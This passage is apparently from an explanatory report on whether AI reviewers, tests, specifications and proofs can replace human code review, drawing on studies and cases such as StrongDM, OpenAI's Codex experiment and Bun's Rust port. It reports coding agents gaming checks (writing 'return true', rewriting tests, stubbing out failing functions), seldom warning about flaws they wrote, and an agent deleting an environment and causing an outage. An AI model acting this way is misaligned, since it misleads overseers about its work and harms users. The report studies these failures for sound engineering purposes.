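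Using a different model for review is an obvious remedy. Song (2026) tested it in *When Does a Second Model Help?* on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews of the same piece by the same model, in separate sessions, shared 52 to 62 percent of their combined findings. Reviews by Claude and a model from another company shared 37 to 46 percent.

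In the main comparison, one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of the planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7 percent. The two models still tended to miss the same errors. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, and together they found 85 different errors, compared with the roughly 96 expected if their catches had been independent.

The mixed pair may have done better mainly because GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance. Song relied on an automatic system to match findings to errors and didn't check its accuracy by hand. Song also could not check the records of Claude's reviews against Claude's raw output. Only a third of the material was code.

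*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested all four pairings of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as writer and reviewer on 116 programming problems. One model wrote a program, and the same model or the other one reviewed it and returned a final version. The reviewer could not run the code. Hidden tests then showed which wrong programs the reviewer had fixed and which correct ones it had broken.

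| Author | Reviewer | Wrong programs before review | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 33 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 33 | 26 | 5 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 wrong programs, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes. When it reviewed Opus 4.7's programs, it fixed no more of the wrong ones than Opus 4.7 did and broke many more of the correct ones. A team therefore can't assume that a different model will review code better than the model that wrote it, especially if the different model is weaker.

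These problems were self-contained and much simpler to define than changes to a large codebase. A model may also have fixed some programs through luck on a second attempt rather than by finding the original mistake. In at least one case, the reviewer only had to remove formatting marks that had prevented the test system from reading the program. A reviewer that leaves comments can't directly break working code, although it can persuade the author to make a change that does.

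A team can also start the reviewer in a fresh session, so that it doesn't see the author's reasoning and adopt the same assumptions. Song found little benefit from this. Claude found 27.1 percent of the planted errors in a fresh session and 28.3 percent in the conversation where it had produced the work. Its precision was higher in the fresh session (31.5 percent versus 26.2 percent), but the overall difference could be due to chance. Both kinds of review found mostly the same errors. But the fresh reviewer didn't see the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the conversation.

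Running the code gives evidence that doesn't depend on how the model reads it. The bookshop's checkout crashes on a gift-card order whether or not the reviewer expected it to. But the reviewer still has to choose what to run and decide what result is correct. If both agents mistakenly think the bookshop wants to limit each customer to using a discount code once, the program can pass every test they write and still turn away customers who use a code in a second order.

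*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that tests based on language models' output missed bugs in human-written code much more often than bugs in model-written code. The paper attributes this to tests that mirror the models' own typical errors. That may help when an agent wrote the code, but not when the agent that wrote the tests misunderstood the requirement too.

### The missing experiment

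No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned some code changes to human review and others to AI review, then counted the defects that each missed. Some related experiments vary what reviewers believe about the code's author. In one, described by Rahman and colleagues, Singh and colleagues showed 385 developers code revisions labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect on whether developers accepted a revision, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The experiment studied human reviewers and did not compare them with AI reviewers.

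To measure what human review adds, a company could give every change an AI review and randomly choose half of the changes for human review as well. It would then compare the reverts, bug fixes and incidents that each group caused over the following months. Random assignment would prevent the company from sending easy changes to AI and difficult ones to people, a practice that makes ordinary records hard to interpret. If the company also wanted to know which defects both would catch, the human reviewers would need to read the changes before seeing the AI's comments.

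Such a trial seems practical. Suppose 2 percent of changes cause a noticeable fault when both people and AI review them, and 3 percent do when only AI does. A standard calculation shows that a company would need about 3,800 changes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The business-software company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could fill both groups in a little over a month. Serious outages and security flaws are rarer and would take longer to study. If removing human review doubled their rate from one change in 1,000 to two, the same company would need about 23,500 changes in each group, and filling both would take nearly seven months.

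## What defects and vulnerabilities reach users in AI-written code?

Researchers have traced dozens of published security flaws to AI-written code, and the code in open-source projects tends to become more complicated after they adopt a coding agent. But several of the most quoted figures don't compare AI-written code with human-written code, and none of them shows how many faults a human reviewer would have stopped.

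### What changed in projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), one of the more careful long-term studies, examines Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It matched 806 GitHub projects that had added Cursor's configuration files, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 projects that had the same main programming language and a similar recent history but showed no sign of adopting Cursor. It followed both groups from January 2024 to August 2025.

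The researchers used projects that had not adopted Cursor, including some that later did, to estimate what each adopter's figures would have been without it. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading because projects grow and change anyway. They measured quality with SonarQube, a program that searches code for patterns associated with bugs, security holes and poor maintainability.

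Cursor adoption raised the number of SonarQube warnings by 30.3 percent and code complexity, a score for how hard the code is to follow, by 41.6 percent. Both increases lasted. Developers also added 28.6 percent more lines of code a month on average, but most of that gain came in the first two months.

But larger programs produce more warnings. In a second analysis that controlled for codebase size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9 percent. Adopters therefore seem to have had more warnings mainly because they had more code. The added complexity is a particular problem for human review, because the next reviewer has to understand that code.

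SonarQube warnings are an imperfect measure of escaped defects, because some are false alarms and many real faults don't trigger one. The researchers didn't know which models the developers used, but those available in 2024 and early 2025 were much weaker than today's. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time rather than with purely human work. Half of the projects that adopted Cursor had three contributors or fewer, and many of these may have had little human review to begin with.

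*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 public files attributed to AI tools, of which 12.1 percent had at least one detectable security weakness. The study had no comparison group of similar files written by people, so that figure is hard to interpret.

### How current agents copy old vulnerabilities

Newer models still write exploitable code, especially when the surrounding code is already insecure. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested this at 20 places in widely used C and C++ projects that once had a memory-safety flaw. Such a flaw lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and attackers can often exploit it.

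The researchers cut out the code at each place and asked an agent to rewrite it from a short description that didn't mention the danger. Each task had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere in the project mostly included the necessary safety check and one where it mostly didn't. They then built the program and fed it an input known to trigger the original flaw.

They ran this test on five models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3. On average, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91 percent to 42 percent.

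The effect was much smaller when the agents didn't need the existing code. In a second experiment, three of the models built 96 small web applications alongside finished, unrelated applications. Compared with working in an empty project, the share of correct and secure applications was 3.4 percentage points lower when the existing applications were insecure and 4.4 points higher when they were secure.

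Instructions helped only partly. A general reminder to follow good security practice brought GPT-5.6 Sol to 100 percent in the secure C and C++ projects, but only to 68 percent in the insecure ones. Telling agents to follow the project's existing style made them copy insecure code more often.

When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to check their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents found the flaw 69.9 percent of the time on average. But Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in only 11.8 percent of cases when it first delivered vulnerable code, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When the researchers asked the agents to explain their choices, about three-quarters of the explanations were that the code followed a similar part of the project.

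This is a point in favour of AI review, since even the model that wrote a flaw could often find it when asked to look. But it still missed nearly a third of the flaws. Human reviewers may struggle to spot them too, because code that matches the rest of the project looks right.

These percentages don't measure how often agents write vulnerabilities in everyday work, because the researchers chose places where someone had already made a dangerous mistake. No human programmers attempted the same tasks, and none of this code reached users.

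### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts flaws that reached released software. For each published vulnerability, the team traces the software's history from the change that fixed it back to the change that introduced it. According to the team's description of its method, it then looks for the signatures AI tools leave in commits and has a language model judge whether the AI-written code caused the problem.

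Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the tracker linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools and rated 43 of them critical or high. The monthly number rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

The 78 are under 0.2 percent of the 46,831 security advisories the team had scanned. This small share does not show that AI-written code is unusually safe. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register, for *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, that an earlier count of 74 was a lower bound and not a ratio. Developers can remove an AI tool's signature, or the tool may never leave one. OpenClaw, an AI agent program that its developers appear to have written largely with AI, has more than 300 advisories, but the team could confirm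 AI's part in only about 20. Only 24 percent of the scanned advisories came with a fix that the team could trace back.

The monthly rise doesn't show that AI-written code is getting worse either. Developers were merging far more of it by March 2026, and some of the flaws published that month may have come from older models. To calculate a flaw rate and compare it with that of human-written code, the researchers would need to know how many AI-written changes people had released and how many flaws a similar number of human-written changes contained. The tracker's public list gives each flaw's severity and the AI tool involved, but not whether anyone reviewed the change.

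### Good reviews, then more incidents

In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding* (2026), 94 percent of technology leaders rated AI-written code as higher quality than human-written code at review. But 78 percent reported more incidents once it was running, and 86 percent said senior engineers were spending more time on emergencies and repairs. According to New Relic's blog, 82 percent said AI-written code had caused at least one major production failure in the past six months.

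New Relic sells software for monitoring programs while they run, so it benefits if customers believe that review misses serious faults. But its explanation is plausible. Language models write code that follows familiar patterns and style rules, with few obvious errors, so the code does well on whatever a reviewer can check quickly. The problems come from missing context and wrong assumptions about the rest of the system.

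*AI code praised in review, but faults rise in production* (Tarre, 2026) describes a survey of 200 technology decision-makers in the United States, who may not review code themselves. The survey is weak evidence that AI-written code is more prone to faults in production, because respondents reported whether incidents had increased, not how many there were per change released. A company that ships twice as much code should expect more incidents even if the quality of the code hasn't changed.

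A survey of 322 Japanese engineers has the same problem. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Increases Engineer Workload and Software Defects in Japan* (2026) says that 78.6 percent had experienced bugs caused by AI-written code, but presumably even more of them had experienced bugs caused by people.

### What happened at Amazon

Amazon says AI-written code caused none of its outages in early March 2026, although they became a popular example of AI-written code breaking things. The company and the press agree that its shopping site had several outages within about a week, that managers discussed them at a meeting on 10 March, and that one outage involved bad advice from an AI tool.

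Much of the rest comes from leaked internal documents. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Amazon lost 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March that showed customers the wrong delivery times, and that its AI assistant Q contributed to the outage. Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in a second outage on 5 March, after someone deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, writes that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and the second left this out.

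Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has a reason to play down their part, but it also says the Financial Times has corrected some of its first claims. The deleted reference doesn't show which account is right, since Amazon could have removed it because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

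The accounts also differ on what Amazon did next. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated the Financial Times' report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this. According to NDTV, Amazon began requiring two reviewers for changes to about 335 critical systems during a 90-day "code safety reset". Amazon's denial concerned special rules for engineers who use AI tools, so it can be accurate even if everyone's changes to those systems now require more review.

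Even if the leaked documents are right, we can learn little from the outages about whether AI can replace human reviewers. The larger outage followed a change that skipped the approval process, so no reviewer had a proper chance to stop it. In the outdated wiki case, a colleague could have helped only if they knew the advice was wrong. But Amazon's reported decision to add reviewers suggests its managers thought more human checking would help, at least for a while.

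An earlier dispute was about an agent's actions, not its code. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a cloud outage in December 2025 by deleting and re-creating an environment, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon blamed a person for setting access permissions wrongly, and said the outage affected one service in one region. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to running systems. Ordinary code review, by humans or AI, would probably not have prevented this outage, because an agent with enough access can break a running service without opening a pull request.

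### Faults that a diff hides

A reviewer can read every changed line and still be unable to see a fault. In the tests on known bugs described earlier, most weren't visible in the diff. Four kinds of fault are especially easy to miss when reading only the diff.

Concurrency faults appear only when two things happen at almost the same time. Suppose the online bookshop has one copy of a novel left. For each order, the program reads the stock count, accepts the order if the count is at least one, and saves the new count. Ana and Ben order the novel within a few milliseconds of each other.

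| Step | Ana's order | Ben's order | Stock on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the stock: 1 | | 1 |
| 2 | | Reads the stock: 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Accepts the order and saves 0 | | 0 |
| 4 | | Accepts the order and saves 0 | 0 |

The shop has sold the same copy twice. Each line of code looks sensible, and a test that places one order at a time will pass. To find the problem, a reviewer has to imagine two orders overlapping. The usual fix is to have the database check and reduce the stock in a single step, so that no other order can change the stock in between.

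Faults can also come from how separate services interact. Suppose the shop's payment service takes up to three seconds to charge a card, and a new version of the checkout repeats any request that gets no answer within two seconds. Some customers will pay twice unless the payment service detects repeated requests. The diff shows only a reasonable-looking retry, while evidence of the three-second delay is in another team's code, or perhaps only in that team's records of past outages.

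Missing authorisation checks are hard to notice because the fault is code that was left out. Suppose a new page shows an invoice when a customer enters its number. The code checks that the customer has logged in, but not that the invoice is theirs, so anyone with an account can read other people's invoices by trying different numbers. The Georgia Tech list includes a flaw of this general type in a program called MyTube, where someone who hadn't logged in could gain administrator rights by registering a passkey, a kind of login credential. The tracker attributes the faulty code to Claude Code.

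Code can do what its description says and still be wrong if the requirements were wrong. The bookshop may promise refunds within 30 days of delivery, while the person who set the task wrote "30 days after the order". The agent then writes the wrong rule, a clear description of it and tests that confirm it. A reviewer has to know the shop's policy to catch the mistake.

Whether a person or an AI is more likely to find these faults depends mostly on the information each has. A colleague who dealt with last year's double charges may spot the dangerous retry immediately, while a person who knows only what is in the diff may miss it. An AI reviewer that can search both services' code might also find the retry, and it can check every change without getting tired, but it can't find a policy that nobody wrote down.

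### More faults, or just more code?

For most faults in AI-written code that reach users, we don't know whether a human reader would have noticed them, though people often conclude that someone should have read the code. Human reviewers had caught 36 percent of the known bugs that Claude Opus 5 missed in the test described earlier, and even that share depends on how the researchers chose the bugs. Reviewers can also read the code and still miss a fault, as 41 percent did twice with a planted vulnerability.

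It can even be unclear whether AI wrote the faulty part. *VibeGuard* (2026) treats the leak of Claude Code's source code on 31 March 2026 as a failure of AI-written software, because the product's lead developer had said Claude Code wrote all of his contributions. But the paper also attributes the leak to a mistake in how Anthropic packaged the software for release. The developer's remark doesn't show who or what wrote the packaging settings, or whether anyone reviewed them.

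Totals are also misleading when the amount of code is growing. The number of faults that reach users is

changes × share of changes with a fault × share of those faults that review misses

Suppose a team used to merge 1,000 changes a month, 5 percent of them had a serious fault, and reviewers caught 40 percent of the faults. Thirty faults a month then reached users. After the team adopted agents, that number rose to 90. At least three things could explain the increase.

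| | Changes | Changes with a fault | Faults caught in review | Faults that reach users | Per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 1,000 | 5% | 40% | 30 | 3 |
| More code of the same quality | 3,000 | 5% | 40% | 90 | 3 |
| More code, and worse | 2,000 | 7.5% | 40% | 90 | 4.5 |
| More code and weaker review | 2,000 | 5% | 10% | 90 | 4.5 |

In all three cases, a manager answering New Relic's survey would report more incidents. Weaker review contributed to the rise only in the last case. If the code itself got worse, stricter review would help, but the team might gain more by improving the agents' instructions or fixing the insecure code that the agents copy.

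Real-world data are mixed. At the business-software company that nearly doubled its pull requests per developer, the share of reverts fell slightly, which is consistent with more code of the same quality. The rise in warnings after projects adopted Cursor also seems to come mostly from there being more code. But volume alone can't explain why incidents per merged pull request more than tripled in the Faros data. Those pull requests also became about 50% larger, so if larger changes cause proportionally more incidents, the remaining increase is roughly twofold. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of that increase came from AI.

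A steady rate can still leave users worse off. If a company releases three times as many changes at the same rate, its customers encounter three times as many faults, and the extra features may not make up for them. To keep escaped faults at 30 in the example, a team that merges 3,000 changes would have to catch 80 percent of the faults instead of 40 percent.

A company can learn more from its own incidents if it records which change caused each one, whether an agent wrote that change, who or what reviewed it, and whether the fault was visible in the diff. It also needs the same records for changes that caused no incidents. Otherwise it may find that AI reviewers approved 80 percent of the changes that caused incidents and not realise that they approve 80 percent of all its changes.

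## Can tests and specifications stand in for reading the code?

Tests can replace much of the reading when an older program and a large test suite already define correct behaviour. New software has no such definition until someone writes one. StrongDM and a team at OpenAI have built new software with little or no human review, but neither appears to have published how many faults reached its users.

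### Why check behaviour instead of text?

The online bookshop's customers never see its code, but they notice whether the discount works and whether the shop charges their card only once. Two programs that look completely different can do the same thing, and one wrong character can break a tidy program. On this view, reading code was always an indirect way to check behaviour, because a reviewer has to work out from the diff what the program will do, whereas running a test shows what it does.

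StrongDM sums up its method as "validation replaces code review". Compilers are a precedent, since programmers trust them to turn code into processor instructions and hardly anyone reads the output. But a programming language has exact rules for what that output must do. An agent usually gets a few paragraphs of English, so someone still has to decide what counts as correct and turn that decision into a check.

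A check is of little use if the agent can pass it without doing the job. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) asks how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the program and its tests, and calls this perhaps the most consequential question in software development.

### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

According to McCarthy, StrongDM's agents took shortcuts to pass narrow tests, such as writing "return true". Suppose a test checks that an accountant is allowed to open the payroll file. A function that contains only "return true" passes, but it also lets everyone else open the file. An agent can also rewrite a test to match faulty code if the tests are in the codebase.

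The team therefore wrote scenarios, each describing something a user does from start to finish. It often keeps them outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. They are similar to a holdout set, the data machine-learning researchers keep back during training to check whether a model has learned anything general. Willison compares the scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside team, which is expensive but very effective.

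Much of StrongDM's software has AI agents inside it, so the same request can produce different results. The team uses a language model to judge the runs and calls the resulting score satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs

An average like this can hide a serious fault. Suppose the team runs 50 scenarios 20 times each. Forty-nine always succeed, but in the other, a dismissed employee keeps access to the company's files every time. Satisfaction is 98 percent, but the software is unfit to release. Someone has to decide which scenarios must never fail. The model that judges the runs can also make mistakes.

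StrongDM's software works with other companies' services, which limit how often anyone can use them. The team therefore built working imitations of six of them: Okta, which manages logins, and Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. Willison, who saw a demonstration in October 2025, understood that agents built each imitation from the service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, aimed for full compatibility with the ready-made code that developers use to connect to the real service. StrongDM can now run thousands of scenarios an hour and simulate failures that would be dangerous to cause in a real service.

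This method could catch some faults that don't show in a diff. In the bookshop's double-charging problem, the second charge would appear if a simulated payment service waited three seconds before answering. But someone has to know or guess that the real service can be that slow, and the documentation may not mention it.

Thousands of test runs can still miss a rare fault. If a fault has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 runs, the chance of seeing it in 3,000 runs is about 3 percent. A service that handles a million requests a day would hit the same fault about ten times a day.

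McCarthy's account gives no satisfaction scores, defect or incident counts, or comparison with reviewed code. Those results would be especially useful because the software manages who has access to what, and Willison calls security software the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code. The method is also expensive. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, or about $20,000 a month, and Willison finds the approach far less interesting at that price. Delinea (2026), another access-security company, announced on 5 March that it had completed its purchase of StrongDM. The AI team appears to have published no results since then.

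### OpenAI's million lines

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a larger experiment at OpenAI in more detail. Lopopolo reports that his team spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. Codex wrote everything, including the tests. The team grew from three engineers to seven, merged about 1,500 pull requests, and ended up with about a million lines, including documentation and internal tools. Hundreds of OpenAI employees used the product, and Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

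People could review pull requests but didn't have to. Codex reviewed its own change, asked other agents to review it, and answered their comments, repeating this until they all approved. People could hardly have read all the code. At 400 lines an hour, one pass through a million lines takes 2,500 hours, roughly all the working time of three engineers over five months.

The team focused on giving Codex ways to check its own work. Codex could start a separate copy of the application for each change, click through it, and read its logs and response times. When it fixed a bug, it could record one video of the failure and another of the repaired program. The team also enforced a strict architecture. Each part of the business logic had a fixed set of layers, from basic data types to the user interface, and automated checks rejected any forbidden dependency between them.

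When something goes wrong, the team tries to turn the lesson into a rule. In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* (April 2026), Lopopolo said that if an alert reveals a network request with no timeout (a limit on how long the program waits for an answer), he asks Codex to add one and to write down that every network request needs one. Such a rule applies to all later code, while a human reviewer's comment usually improves one change. One interviewer worried that these rules might need exceptions nobody had thought of.

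The code still deteriorated. Codex copied patterns it found in the codebase, including bad ones, and for a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up the code. The team later wrote down general principles and set agents to look for code that broke them. The agents propose fixes, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Lopopolo says the approach has worked well so far, but he doesn't know whether the design of a fully agent-written system will stay coherent over years.

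Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, observes in *Harness Engineering* (2026) that the measures in this account all aim at internal quality and maintainability. She finds no verification that the product does what it should. She adds that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Her criticism about verification is a little too strong, since Codex did run the application and reproduce bugs. But Lopopolo gives no defect counts and doesn't explain how the team checked that Codex's tests were any good.

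He does say that people's capacity to test the product became the bottleneck. The team had removed mandatory review but then had to wait for human testing, as in the earlier example of agents that open 15 changes a day.

By April, most human review happened after code was merged. Lopopolo said he read a sample of the code to see where the agents were struggling, much as the head of a 500-person engineering group might. A person still prepared each release, and someone had to approve a quick test of the application before users got it. The "0% human review" in the interview's title therefore refers only to review before merging.

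The agents' reviews were also less strict than the loop suggests. At first, the author agent acted on every comment, and some pull requests never settled. The team then told the reviewers to favor merging and leave out low-priority problems, and it allowed the author agent to reject or postpone their suggestions. These changes were a reasonable way to end the back-and-forth, but they make "all reviewers are satisfied" weaker evidence that the code is right.

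Lopopolo stressed that the team had started with an empty codebase and that others shouldn't assume the method works generally. The product was a desktop application, which doesn't need to be as reliable as a payment network.

In June, Lopopolo said his team had reached 70 pull requests per engineer per week, according to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026). Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, gives the starting rate as 3.5 a week, but Lopopolo's own article says 3.5 a day. The real increase is therefore probably about fourfold, not twentyfold. Tessl's summary of the interview doesn't give a defect rate either.

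### When an old program defines the answer

The case for relying on tests is strongest when a program is translated into another language, because the new version should do exactly what the old one did. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, and it has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic owns Bun and employs its creator, Jarred Sumner, and a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did much of the work, so the article also advertises Anthropic's products.

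Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the pull request added just over a million lines. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The AI work cost about $165,000 at list prices.

The tests were unusually good evidence for two reasons. People had built up the suite over years to check the Zig version, so the agents that wrote the Rust code hadn't also decided what counted as correct. The suite was written in TypeScript, a third language, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux it had about 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version only when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and he confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any.

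In addition to using tests, Sumner had agents review the code. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewers saw only the diff, not the author agent's reasoning. They were useful partly because the agents writing the code took shortcuts here too. When Sumner asked them to get every component to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They also began to write long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification.

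Sumner also read much of the code himself, with the Zig and Rust versions side by side. The port is therefore an example of one person reading a sample of a huge change, and it doesn't show how well the tests would have worked without his review.

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and his team had fixed them all. The full test suite, the AI reviewers and his own reading had missed every one. One fault came from a line that checks an assumption and also adds a file to a list. Zig always runs the whole line, but Rust omits its version of the check, including the step that adds the file, from the program that users get. As a result, everything worked in the developers' test version, but some users' pages stopped updating correctly.

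Another fault came from a placeholder number that an agent had put in and nobody had replaced. It cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Apparently none of the tests used more than that, though some real projects do.

Nineteen known faults is a small number for a million new lines, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. Some of those fixes came from work after the translation, and users may still find more regressions. But the port is already in real use. Sumner says Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since 17 June. Willison (2026) checked his own copy of Claude Code in July and found an unreleased version of Bun in it, along with the names of 563 Rust files.

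Few changes have a test suite like this. The bookshop's new discount rule has no older version to compare it with, and most of what the OpenAI team built had none either.

### Would maintainers accept code that passes?

Ordinary bug fixes usually have only a few tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers whether such fixes were good enough to merge. The fixes were for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a fix, and the benchmark then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. These tests are much narrower than StrongDM's scenarios, which are also hidden from the agent.

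Four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the problems. METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each submission. They accepted only 68 percent of the human-written fixes, so part of any rejection rate comes from differences in taste and standards.

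METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would score 50 percent. After the adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than scores based on the tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests.

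Maintainers rejected some of these fixes because the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else, and the tests had missed those failures. They rejected many others for reasons that someone who cares only about behaviour could dismiss, such as wordiness or ignoring the project's conventions. Code quality made up more of the complaints about some newer models. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, for example, many fixes went from failing the tests to passing them and being rejected only for poor code quality.

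METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what AI can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a change after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, though METR told them the fixes had passed tests. But METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made it easier for the AI-written fixes to pass review.

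*Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) notes that OpenAI argued in February 2026 that the benchmark no longer measures progress at the frontier well, because of flawed tests and because models had seen some of the material in training. The gap METR found may be a different size for current models or for a company with better tests.

### What a passing test leaves open

Tests can't catch a wrong requirement, such as the bookshop's mistaken refund date. Writing a detailed specification first gives people a chance to notice the error before any code exists. Lopopolo told Tessl that his team often builds the program first, discusses it, and then derives the specification from the code, because a team finds it easier to react to a working program than to imagine one.

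When his team wanted to share a tool called Symphony as a specification, it used three agents. One wrote a specification from the existing code, another built a new version from the specification alone, and a third compared the two versions and suggested corrections. They repeated this until the tool could be reliably rebuilt from the specification. This shows that the specification is complete, but not that it is right, because if the original program had a bug that nobody noticed, the specification may require that bug.

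Tests also cover only some of the situations a program can meet. If the bookshop's checkout depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the customer has a gift card or is ordering from abroad, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and a team could test them all. With 20 conditions there are more than a million. Most combinations will work as expected, but the gift-card crash at the start of this account happened because nobody had tested a particular pair of conditions together.

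Security is harder still, because an attacker looks for things that the program shouldn't do, and there is no natural list of those. After merging the Rust version of Bun, Sumner's team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to see whether it fails. About 100 billion runs of Bun's parsers, the parts that interpret files, led to around 15 pull requests, which people review, with fixes for problems that a suite of more than a million checks had missed.

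Tests also can't easily show whether the next change will be difficult. Two versions of the checkout can behave identically even if one keeps the discount rules in one place and the other repeats them in nine. When the shop changes a rule, someone will have to find all nine. OpenAI's automated architecture checks address part of this problem by testing the code's structure as well as its behaviour. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to measure more of it with a benchmark called FrontierCode. According to AI Beat (2026), open-source maintainers wrote the marking criteria, which are based on whether they would merge the code.

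### What proof can settle

Formal proof avoids one weakness of tests, which only try examples. A team writes a specification in mathematical language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that the code satisfies it for every permitted input. An agent can write the proof as well as the code. Nobody has to trust the agent or read the proof, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

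Suppose the bookshop calculates the price after a discount as

final price = max(0, price − discount)

and wants to be sure that the final price is never negative and never more than the original price. Neither the price nor the discount can be below zero. If the discount is no larger than the price, the final price is price − discount, which lies between zero and the price. If the discount is larger, the final price is zero. Those are the only two cases, so the rule holds for every possible order, and no test could add to that.

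But a function that makes every book free also satisfies this specification. The shop can rule that out by adding that the final price must equal price − discount whenever the discount is no larger than the price. The shop still has to decide whether discounts apply to postage, which no proof can settle. A proof also depends on its assumptions. If it assumes that orders are processed one at a time, the shop could still sell its last copy of a novel to two people who order at the same moment.

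Rust is a current, small-scale example. Its compiler automatically guarantees a few properties of most of the code, though it doesn't prove that a whole program is correct. One guarantee is that the program won't use a piece of memory after releasing it, a mistake that causes crashes and security holes. Many of Bun's past bugs were of this kind, which is the main reason Sumner wanted to switch languages. Ordinary Rust code with this mistake doesn't compile, whether a person or an agent wrote it, so reviewers don't have to look for it.

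The guarantee has gaps, because about 4 percent of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the author is responsible for following rules that the compiler can't check. Many of these blocks connect Bun to code in other languages. In one case, an agent passed memory to a C library and then released it while the library still needed it. The code compiled, but an AI reviewer found the fault before the merge.

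The compiler also accepted the code behind all 19 regressions, because none of its rules describe what Bun is supposed to do. When projects ran into the lower limit on filenames, Rust stopped the program instead of letting it write to the wrong part of memory. That prevented a possible security problem, but the program still crashed.

A team that wants proof of more than memory safety has to write down what the program should do, precisely enough for a machine to check. People then have to read that specification instead of the code, which saves effort only if the specification is shorter or easier to understand than the code.

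## Can an AI decide which changes need a human reviewer?

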